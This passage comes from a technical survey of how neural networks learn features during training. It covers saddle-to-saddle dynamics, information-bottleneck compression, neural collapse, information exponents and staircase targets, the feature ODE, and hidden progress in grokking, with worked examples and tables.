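The structure of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank, plus a small random perturbation. The loss dropped immediately, since the weights weren't near a saddle, and then showed plateaus as the network learned the missing modes. When the starting rank was already high enough for the task, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau, although the network still ended up with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. So an exponential loss curve doesn't prove that training is lazy.

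Some networks have no intermediate saddles because a single unit can fit the target, as in a linear network with one output. In others, early alignment doesn't lead towards a saddle. The tanh function is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small starting weights first develops weights of rank 1, like a linear network. But once the weights are large, two tanh neurons with proportional weights no longer act as one neuron, and nothing keeps their weights proportional. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that tanh networks generally don't move from saddle to saddle. In these cases the weights still turn before they grow, but the network doesn't learn features in separate steps.

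Deep networks are the largest gap in the theory. Experimenters have seen several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks all relied on an equivalence to linear ones. Its own analysis covers the escape from the first saddle. Zhang and colleagues construct zero-gradient points in networks of any depth, but they analyze how training moves between those points only for two-layer networks. It is also unclear which layers of a deep network gain a unit at each step. In transformers, where skip connections can carry information around a layer, a step might even bring a whole extra layer into use.

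## Late sharpening and compression of features, from 2020

A network's features can keep changing long after it has learned to classify its training data. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that most of training happens in this late stage, when each layer loses input information that the task doesn't need. If so, features would sharpen mainly because irrelevant variation disappears, not because the weights along useful directions grow.

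### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured mutual information in bits. I(T;Y) is how much information a layer's activations T give about the label Y, and I(X;T) is how much they give about which input X the network received. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, a layer that responds differently to each one carries 12 bits of information about the input, while a layer that only separates them into two equal groups carries 1 bit.

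Their main network had up to seven small layers of tanh neurons and sorted each set of 12 binary inputs into one of two classes. To calculate the information, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the training data, and information about the input fell over the next several thousand.

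Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Once the error is small, the average gradient is smaller than the variation in gradients between batches. The weights then drift at random, and the layers lose information they don't need to keep the training error low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. But in their own results, compression also removed information about the label when they trained on only 5% of the inputs.

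### What the bins measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose in all the ReLU layers and never fell.

They explained the difference using a single neuron whose input weight w grows during training. The table shows a version with eight equally likely inputs: ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2. The tanh neuron has 30 bins, and the ReLU neuron has 100 bins between zero and its largest output.

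| Weight w | Information, tanh | Information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

At w = 8, the tanh neuron's outputs are all so close to −1 or 1 that they fall into the two outermost bins. But they are still eight different numbers, and a later layer could in principle separate them. The neuron carries 3 bits at every weight in the table, and only the binned estimate changes.

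Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training steps causes compression, and whether compression helps networks generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every step used the whole training set, which removes that randomness. Some networks compressed and still overfitted, while others generalised well without compressing.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to each hidden neuron. Their networks made about 50 mistakes on MNIST, the same as without noise. Information about the input fell when activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, because the noise then made them hard to distinguish. They found that the binned estimate also measures this clustering, so the 2017 experiment had detected a real change in the activations,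 though not strictly a loss of information.

Another way to avoid the estimation problem is to train networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) did this in *Information Bottleneck* and calculated the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed, and only with tanh. However, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression with some activation functions that don't level off at both ends, and inconsistent results with ReLU.

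The link between compression and generalisation has held up worst. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. In most of their experiments, information about the input ended at least a quarter below its peak. They varied the strength of weight decay and compared the final information with accuracy on held-out data. The rank correlation ranged from −0.76, where more compressed networks were more accurate, to 0.86, where they were less accurate. They point out that a layer can compress by losing irrelevant information or by losing information that it needs. Their estimates are reliable only for layers of about ten neurons or fewer, so the study doesn't settle what happens in large networks.

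An experiment by Saxe and colleagues is good evidence for a narrower version of the original claim, that training removes irrelevant variation. They trained a linear network with 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that didn't. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased, and the total never fell. The removal happened during fitting, not in a separate phase afterwards. The stripe experiment of Paccolat and colleagues is consistent with this, since the relevant weights outgrew the others before the network had fitted its first examples.

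### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of one of Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST networks ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits of information. A choice between ten equally likely options contains about the same amount, so the layer had roughly one pattern of activity left per digit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) had found a similar simplification in ordinary image classifiers, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. This simplification has four parts, all concerning the last layer of activations and the linear classifier that takes them as input. C is the number of classes, and a class mean is the average activation for one class, measured from the average over all classes.

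| Property | What happens | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Activations for images of one class converge on the class mean | Scatter within classes relative to scatter between class means |
| Simplex geometry | The class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible | Variation in length, and the average gap between each cosine and −1/(C − 1) |
| Self-duality | The classifier's weight vector for each class points along that class's mean | Squared distance between the weights and the means, after scaling both to the same overall size |
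| Nearest class centre | The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They tried many learning rates, training 480 networks in total. Each network trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing well after it classified almost every training image correctly. In all 21 combinations of network and dataset, the measurements moved towards collapse and kept doing so during this late phase of training.

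With three classes, the class means end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

μ₁ = (1, 0), μ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), μ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

With three classes, the angle between any two class means is 120 degrees, which gives a cosine of −0.5. Three equally spaced means can't be separated by a larger angle, because class means always add up to zero. With ten classes the cosine is −0.11, and with a thousand it is −0.001, so the means are almost perpendicular.

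Suppose a new image produces the activation (0.3, 0.4). The classifier's weight vectors equal the class means, so the scores are 0.30, 0.20 and −0.50, and it predicts class 1. The squared distances to the three means are 0.65, 0.86 and 2.24, so class 1 also has the nearest mean. The two rules must agree because all the means have length 1, which makes the squared distance a constant minus twice the score. Papyan and colleagues proved more generally that, for the best possible classifier, variability collapse and simplex geometry imply the other two properties.

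The measure of variability collapse doesn't show whether a feature has grown or irrelevant variation has disappeared. It divides the within-class scatter by the between-class scatter and averages over classes. If the activations in the example scatter around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions, the measure is 0.12. It falls to a ninth of that if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, or if the standard deviation stays at 0.3 and the triangle triples in size.

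### Why the activations collapse

The usual explanation is the unconstrained-feature model. It assumes that the earlier layers are so flexible that training can move the last-layer activation h of each training image independently. Let W be the classifier's weight matrix and let y be the target, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With squared error and weight decay of strength λ, gradient flow gives

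dh/dt = Wᵀ(y − Wh) − λh

Two images of the same class have the same y, so it cancels when we subtract their equations:

d(h − h′)/dt = −(WᵀW + λ)(h − h′)

The difference between the two activations can only shrink. Meanwhile, the term Wᵀy pushes both in the same direction, so the class mean grows. In this model, amplification and the removal of irrelevant variation happen together, but at different speeds. While W is small, the differences hardly change, so most of the removal happens only after W has grown. Differences along directions that W ignores disappear only through weight decay, which Papyan and colleagues used in every network.

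The model also explains the triangle. It is a two-layer linear network whose input is the identity of the training image, the kind of network Nam uses to explain collapse. If each of the C classes has the same number of images, the labels contain C modes of equal strength. From a small, balanced start, these modes grow to the same final size in both layers. If the hidden layer has at least C neurons, the average activations for the classes are then perpendicular and equal in length. Subtracting their common average gives the simplex, and the balance between the layers aligns the classifier's weights with it.

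Real networks can't move each activation independently, because the same weights process every image. Theorists have been working to account for this constraint. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites work proving that collapse occurs in wide networks trained with weight decay, and another result that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. The second result means that collapse gives the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

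### New images and language models

The unconstrained-feature model does not include the contents of the images, so it predicts the same collapse even if the labels are shuffled at random. A network trained on shuffled labels would learn nothing useful about new images. Collapse on the training set therefore can't by itself explain good generalisation.

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy usually improved during collapse. It rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset between the point when training error reached zero and the end of training, and the median gain across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, it rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for VGG but fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet. They had also chosen the learning rate that gave the best test result at the end of training, which favours late improvement. The gains are therefore weak evidence that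 collapse itself improves test accuracy.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding on training data but reports a "failure of test collapse" (collapse of the activations for new images) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A classifier can still be accurate without test collapse, since an activation only has to be nearer to the mean of the correct class than to the other class means.

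Full collapse is impossible in most language models if each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a class. A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, but the smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and only 768 activations in its last layer. Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and the same text can continue in several ways. If all contexts followed by "the" produced the same activations, the model would have to predict the same next-token probabilities for each of them. Contexts with similar continuations may still cluster, but this is much weaker than the collapse Papyan and colleagues measured.

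### Weights that match the output's sensitivity

Neural collapse describes only the last layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) proposed a rule that applies to every layer, called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). The rule relates a layer's weights to how strongly the network's output depends on each direction of the layer's input. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

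The gradient ∇f(x) here is taken with respect to the input, not the weights, so it lists how fast the output changes as each input entry increases. The average gradient outer product is

G = average over the data of ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of G is the output's average squared sensitivity to one input, summed over outputs if there are several. For a layer with weight matrix W, the corresponding diagonal entry of WᵀW is the total squared weight on that input. The ansatz is that training makes WᵀW proportional to G, or to a power of G.

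A two-layer linear network with two whitened inputs and correct outputs 4x₁ and x₂ has two modes to learn, of strength 4 and 1. If both start at 0.001 and the layers are balanced, the equations for linear networks give the following.

| Time | Diagonal of WᵀW | Diagonal of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.000001 and 0.000001 |
| 2 | 4.0 and 0.05 | 16 and 0.003 |
| End of training | 4 and 1 | 16 and 1 |

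G equals the square of WᵀW throughout, so the ansatz holds exactly with a power of ½, as it does for any two-layer linear network with balanced layers. The example shows almost entirely amplification. An irrelevant third input would have a mode of strength zero, and its entry in WᵀW would take 500 units of time to halve, so it would become negligible because the other weights grew rather than because training had removed it.

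The ansatz fails if the first layer starts much larger than the second. Suppose the first layer begins with a weight of 10 on each input and the second begins at zero. The second layer does nearly all the learning, and WᵀW ends with 100.2 and 100.0 on its diagonal, although G again has 16 and 1. The first layer's weights then barely show which input matters more. Weight decay gradually reduces the imbalance between layers, so it could restore the relation late in training.

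ReLU networks can violate the ansatz even when their layers are balanced. One example is f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂), where x₁ is positive for half of the examples and x₂ for only 1%. Two neurons with all their nonzero weights equal to 1 compute this function exactly, and both diagonal entries of WᵀW are 1. But the output is sensitive to each input only when that input is positive, so the diagonal entries of G are 0.5 and 0.01. No positive power of G is therefore proportional to WᵀW. The network has a feature for x₂, but G gives it little weight because the feature is rarely active.

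## How hard a useful direction is to find, from 2021

Most neurons in the earlier examples turned quickly because the target correlated with the input along the useful direction from the start. Some targets lack this correlation. If the target y is (u·x)², where u is the useful direction, then x and −x have the same target, so their contributions to the average of y·x cancel. A neuron then has to rely on its slight initial tilt towards u, as in the four-cluster task of Frei and colleagues.

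Theorists use single-index targets, y = g(u·x), to measure how long a neuron takes to find a useful direction. These targets depend on the input x only through its component along one unit vector u. The d coordinates of x are usually independent standard Gaussians. The overlap m is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and u, and its magnitude is about 1/√d at the start of training.

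### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that one number largely determines how long the search takes. They trained a single neuron with g as its activation function, used each example once, and rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step so that only their direction could change.

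Almost any function of a Gaussian number z is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials:

z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

The information exponent k is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. A small change to the function can alter k. For example, adding the degree-1 term 3z to z³ − 3z gives z³ and lowers k from 3 to 1.

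Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and the average product of the degree-j polynomial in w·x and the same polynomial in u·x is proportional to m^j. While m is small, the lowest degree matters most, so the correlation between the neuron's output and the target varies as m^k. The gradient depends on the slope of this correlation. Leaving out constants,

dm/dt ≈ m^(k−1)

The table gives the time m takes to reach 1 under this equation. The true overlap slows down as it approaches 1, but this adds little time to the long searches.

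| k | Time for d = 10,000 | Share spent going from m = 0.01 to 0.02 | Time for d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 15% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 51% | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 75% | 500,000 |

For k = 3, a neuron with a negative overlap m moves towards m = 0 and stalls there. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore assume that the initial overlap is positive, which is true for a random neuron half the time.

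This equation covers only turning. To compare turning with growth, take a small ReLU neuron with a = ‖w‖ and the target (u·x)² − 1. Gradient flow gives

dm/dt = 2s·m(1 − m²)

d(ln ‖w‖)/dt = s·m²

where s is a constant. The neuron is only 7% longer when m reaches 0.5, and less than three times as long when m reaches 0.99. In the linear case, it could grow up to sevenfold by then. A slow search thus separates turning from growing more clearly than an easy one does.

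### How many examples the search takes

In one-pass training, each step uses one new example, whose gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all the data. If the step size is δ/d, a step changes m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) in the useful direction, plus a random error of about δ/d. After T steps, the random errors add up to about δ√T/d.

With k = 3, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the first step moves m by about 10⁻¹⁰ in the useful direction and by about 10⁻⁶ at random. The 99 units of time in the table correspond to about 10⁸ steps. By then the random errors add up to about 0.01, as large as the starting overlap. With larger steps, the errors would exceed the overlap before it grew. The search therefore takes about d² examples.

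Reaching a substantial overlap takes about d examples for k = 1, d·ln d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that is about 10¹² examples. After that, about d more examples are enough for any k, so the search uses nearly all the data when k is at least 2 and d is large.

Simulations with 3,000 inputs showed the same contrast. From a random start, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for the target z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5 instead, it converged rapidly for both targets.

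Their proof relies on rescaling the weights after each step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar lower limit of roughly d^(k−1) steps for ordinary stochastic gradient descent when k ≥ 2.

### Why reusing examples helps

A gradient step on an example adds a multiple of y·x to the neuron's weights. If the network trains on the same example again, w·x now contains a term that depends on y, so the second gradient can contain y², y³ and higher powers. These powers may have lower information exponents than y. If y = z³ − 3z, the exponent is 3 for y, 2 for y² and 1 for y³.

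*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to train a two-layer network on any polynomial g. By reusing small batches, the algorithm needs only about d examples, times powers of ln d and a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. The relevant quantity is the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that applying a function to y can give. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. An even polynomial can't reach 1 because any function of an even function is also even and so has no linear part.

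*Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) shortens the search another way, by adding noise to training, averaging the weights over time and then continuing with one-pass training. This takes about d^(k/2) examples, or 10⁶ instead of 10⁸ for k = 3 and d = 10,000. The information exponent therefore describes how hard a direction is to find with plain one-pass training, and other methods can find the same direction with far less data.

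### Staircases and leaps

A target can also depend on several directions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied how learning one direction can make the next easier to find.

Suppose the target is z₁z₂, and a neuron has overlaps m₁ and m₂ with the two directions. Early in training, and again leaving out constants,

dm₁/dt ≈ m₂

dm₂/dt ≈ m₁

Each overlap grows at a rate set by the other, so the search takes as long as for k = 2. Adding z₁ to the target changes the first equation to dm₁/dt ≈ 1 + m₂. The neuron then learns the first direction quickly, and once m₁ is large, m₂ also grows at a rate of about 1. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ is called a staircase because each term adds one new direction to those already learned.

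The difference is larger for longer products. For z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, each overlap grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, as in the k = 4 case. With d = 10,000, the search takes about 5,000 units of time and 10¹² examples. For the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, the search takes a few units of time and a number of examples proportional to d. A kernel method, whose features are fixed, needs at least about d⁴ examples or features for either target, because both have degree 4.

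Abbe and colleagues generalise this with a measure called the leap. For each ordering of the target's terms, they find the largest number of new directions that any one term introduces. The leap is the smallest of these numbers across all orderings. With Gaussian inputs, a direction that first appears through a degree-3 Hermite polynomial counts three times, so the leap of a single-index target that is a single Hermite polynomial equals its information exponent. They conjecture that one-pass training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, with a minimum of about d.

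| Target | New directions per term | Leap | Steps, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | d |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | d³ |

Making a target more complicated can therefore make it much easier to learn. With d = 100 inputs, learning the product of six of them would take about d⁵ = 10¹⁰ steps. Adding the product of the first three to the target reduces this to about d² = 10⁴.

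Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100 inputs that were each 1 or −1. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, and the error fell in separate steps. The plateaus between steps occur because the neurons start out almost perpendicular to the useful directions, which slows learning even for a neuron of full length. In the section on saddles, the plateaus occurred because very small weights took time to grow.

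The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth, except for special choices of the terms' coefficients, but the proof is limited to two-layer networks that learn certain targets from Gaussian inputs, training one layer at a time with modified gradient steps. It establishes the sequence of plateaus only when the leaps get larger during training.

### What a single large step can learn

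One-pass training uses many small steps because the gradient from each example is noisy. Averaging the gradient over a large batch reduces the noise, so a single step can be much larger. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculated how the first step changes a two-layer network's features when the network's width, the input dimension and the number of examples are all of similar size.

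Since the residual starts at about y, the gradient moves neuron i by a multiple of

aᵢ × (the average of y·x·σ′(wᵢ·x))

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Ba and colleagues show that replacing σ′ by its average value changes little. Every neuron then moves along the same vector, the average of y·x, by an amount and with a sign that depend on aᵢ. The change in the weight matrix is therefore almost exactly of rank 1. They call it a spike, and it points along the linear part of the target.

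To test the new features, they froze the first layer and fitted the output weights to fresh examples by ridge regression. After a small step, the fitted model predicted better than one using random features, but no better than the best linear predictor. When the step was larger by a factor of about the square root of the width, the model beat the best linear predictor for some single-index targets. The step adds a different multiple of u·x to each neuron's input. If these multiples are large enough, the neurons respond nonlinearly to u·x in different ways, and their outputs can combine to approximate a curved g.

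*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) shows that a gradient step needs a batch of about d^k examples to find relevant directions, where k is the lowest Hermite degree in the target. With a substantially smaller batch, only a vanishing fraction of each neuron's weight vector lies along those directions. If the target has a linear part, a step with about d examples finds only the direction of that part.

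A network that has found only one direction can sometimes learn a function that also depends on others. Dandi and colleagues compared the targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, using a network whose width was proportional to the number of examples. In both cases, the gradient step found only z₁. The network could still fit z₁z₂ in the first target, because its many random weights already let it represent z₂ linearly and the new feature supplied the factor z₁. For the second target, the step gave no improvement over random features.

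Further steps with fresh batches of about d examples can find more directions, but only those that form a staircase with the ones already learned. Dandi and colleagues illustrate this with two targets:

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂²

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂²

For both targets, the first step finds the direction z₁ + z₂. The squared terms in the first target equal (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂). Once the network has learned z₁ + z₂, this product is linear in z₁ − z₂, so the next step finds that direction too. The squared terms in the second target equal ½[(z₁ + z₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]. This sum has no term linear in z₁ − z₂, and no fixed number of such steps will find that direction when d is large.

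The table compares the total number of examples for each way of training. In the last column, the entries for k = 2 and k > 2 include predictions that Dandi and colleagues did not prove.

| Target | One example per step | One giant step | Many steps, about d examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | d | d | d |
| k = 2 | d·ln d | d² | d·ln d |
| k > 2 | d^(k−1) | d^k | d^(k−1) |
| Staircase | d | at least d² | d |

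For harder targets, a giant step uses data less efficiently than one-pass training with single examples, but many computers can share the work of averaging its gradient. One-pass training has to process the examples one after another.

### Structure in the irrelevant weights

The spikes that Ba and colleagues found lie along the target. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, split each neuron's weights into a part along the directions relevant to the target and a part perpendicular to them. They found that long training with one example per step also creates spikes in the perpendicular part.

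For each example, the update adds the same irrelevant part of the input to every neuron's weights, multiplied by a number that differs between neurons. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on the relevant part of the input, so similar patterns recur throughout training. Groups of neurons therefore develop similar weights on the irrelevant part. Irrelevant variation in a new input shifts many of these neurons together, so the errors don't average out in the output.

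With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this shared component had only about 5.5% of the average squared size of the irrelevant weights as a whole, but it was 40% as large as the average squared weight along the target. Its share per neuron stayed nearly constant as the network and the number of inputs grew, so it was not an artefact of small networks.

In a simulation with ReLU neurons, fixing the directions of the irrelevant weights gave a lower test error than ordinary training, although the relevant weights grew at a similar rate. Demir and Doğan point out that this also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes. The intervention also requires knowing the relevant directions in advance. But the result shows that a network can find the right direction and still lose accuracy because of how training changes its other weights.

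### The feature ODE

The information exponent gives the order of magnitude of the search time but doesn't predict the loss curve of a particular network. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) proposes a small set of ordinary differential equations to predict that curve. A shallow MLP here is a fully connected network with two layers. The paper also drops the assumption that all inputs have the same variance. Input i has variance γᵢ, and zᵢ is that input rescaled to variance 1.

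They replace the network with a simpler model that transforms the inputs linearly, forms all possible products of the results, and adds these up with trainable weights. For simple targets, only a few numbers then matter. For z₁ + z₁z₂, the loss is

½(1 − c₁b₁a₁)² + ½(1 − c₂b₂a₁a₂)²

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the first layer passes on the two inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the output weights of the two terms. The constant c₁ is proportional to √γ₁ and c₂ to √(γ₁γ₂), with factors that depend on the activation function. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the expressions in brackets, gradient flow gives

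da₁/dt = c₁r₁b₁ + c₂r₂b₂a₂

da₂/dt = c₂r₂b₂a₁

db₁/dt = c₁r₁a₁

db₂/dt = c₂r₂a₁a₂

Without the second term, these are the equations for one mode of a two-layer linear network, apart from the constant c₁. The staircase effect comes from a₁, which grows as the network learns z₁ and then speeds up both a₂ and b₂.

Turnbull and colleagues derive approximate learning times for a target with one term. Each a starts at a₀ = 1/√d and each b at zero. The last column of the table is for 100 inputs with variance 0.01 each, an activation factor of 1 and targets scaled to variance 1. In this case, a₀ = 0.1, and c is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 for targets of degree 1, 2 or 3.

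| Target | Predicted learning time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | ln(2/(a₀√c))/c | 41 |
| z₁² − 1 | π/(2√2·c·a₀) | 1,110 |
| z₁z₂ | π/(2·c·a₀) | 1,570 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 1/(√3·c·a₀²) | 57,700 |

The equations predict that z₁z₂ takes √2 times as long to learn as z₁² − 1 when everything else is equal, and this held in the experiments. Across many targets, the predicted times matched those of trained networks closely for linear terms and slightly less well for quadratic terms in high-variance inputs. Turnbull and colleagues did not test cubic targets because training would have taken too long.

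The equations also roughly predicted when the loss would drop for staircases with two and three terms, in networks of 8,192 neurons. But the steps appeared only when the inputs had very different variances, about 0.02 and 0.00002 in the two-term case. Each of these experiments used a single random seed. Turnbull and colleagues call the agreement surprising because they did not derive the equations from the network by a rigorous series of approximations.

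The equations don't describe the search for an unknown direction. They apply only if each relevant input keeps its own strength a, which excludes even the simple target z₁ + z₂, where the first layer has to combine two inputs. For the targets they cover, the weights align with the relevant inputs only because the weights on those inputs grow.

The equations also treat the first layer as a whole, so they can't represent specialised neurons. For a target made of z₁² − 1 and z₂² − 1, about 500 neurons came to respond far more strongly than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than the equations predicted. Specialisation was much weaker for z₁ + z₁z₂, and the predictions remained accurate. Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't capture neuron-level behaviour, such as groups of neurons specialising in different frequencies when a network learns modular addition.

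## Features that form before or after test accuracy moves, from 2022

In the slow searches described in the previous section, a neuron could spend most of training turning towards a useful direction while the loss barely changed. Test accuracy can also fail to reveal progress, even after a network fits its training data perfectly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with each number presented as an unrelated symbol. When they trained on half of the division table, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

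The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table that combined rearrangements of five objects, when the networks trained on roughly 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes tested. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the table.

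In two studies of grokking, researchers worked out what happens inside the network between fitting the training data and the later rise in test accuracy. They used tasks simple enough that they could recognise the useful features.

### Hidden progress on parities

In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n random numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The product of any other subset is uncorrelated with the label, even if the subset differs by only one input. Someone guessing subsets therefore gets no hint until the guess is right. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 subsets to try.

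In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on this task, with up to 30 inputs and k up to 4. Every step used fresh examples, so the networks had nothing to memorise. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In nearly all of them, accuracy stayed close to chance for a long time and then rose quickly.

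The timing doesn't fit a blind search that eventually gets lucky, though this looks like one. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples also took similar amounts of time.

A small example shows how the first training update can distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, all its weights are 1, and the label y is x₁x₂. If training simply rewards outputs that agree with the label, the first update to weight i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ, with inactive examples counted as zero. This average is 0.19 for each of the two relevant weights and −0.06 for each of the others. For the relevant input x₁, y·x₁ equals x₂, while for an irrelevant input such as x₃, y·x₃ is a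 product of three inputs. The neuron is active when most inputs are positive, which correlates more strongly with a single input than with a product of three.

With 51 inputs, the ratio between the two updates grows to 49, but the larger update shrinks to 0.056. For larger k, the useful part of the gradient is smaller still, and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the task this way, but their proof requires even k, specially chosen starting weights and very large batches. In their experiments, networks also learned the task with batches of one example.

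The measure of hidden progress was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while accuracy was flat, and it distinguished these runs from ones trained on meaningless labels.

They also analysed a simplified network under gradient flow, which has no noise. The network divides the inputs into k blocks, each with one relevant input, and multiplies together the weighted sums of the blocks. Only the relevant weights change. With three blocks of 101 inputs and every weight starting at 1, the relevant weight v in each block obeys dv/dt = v². It becomes infinite after one unit of time, so the table gives times as a share of that total.

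| Share of time | Relevant weight | Cosine with the useful direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 50.0% |
| 67% | 3 | 0.29 | 50.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 0.45 | 52.8% |
| 91% | 11 | 0.74 | 69% |
| 95% | 21 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 97% | 31 | 0.95 | 99.7% |

The cosine more than quadruples before accuracy reaches 53%. Accuracy lags because a prediction is correct only when none or two of the three sums have the wrong sign, and the irrelevant inputs still determine most of the signs. With 10,001 inputs per block, accuracy would stay below 51% for 97% of the time.

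When Barak and colleagues instead trained networks repeatedly on a small set of parity examples, with weight decay, the networks also grokked, fitting the set first and generalising much later.

### The three phases of grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm inside a network that groks. Their one-layer transformer, with 512 neurons, learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used all the training pairs, so one step is one epoch (a full pass through the data), and there was no noise from sampling small batches.

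Like the modular addition networks described earlier, the finished network uses waves, with five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To score a candidate answer c for a + b, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over these frequencies k. Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer. For an answer that is wrong by 8, frequency 14 gives 0.998, but frequency 35 gives −0.99. If the five cosines have equal weight, this wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

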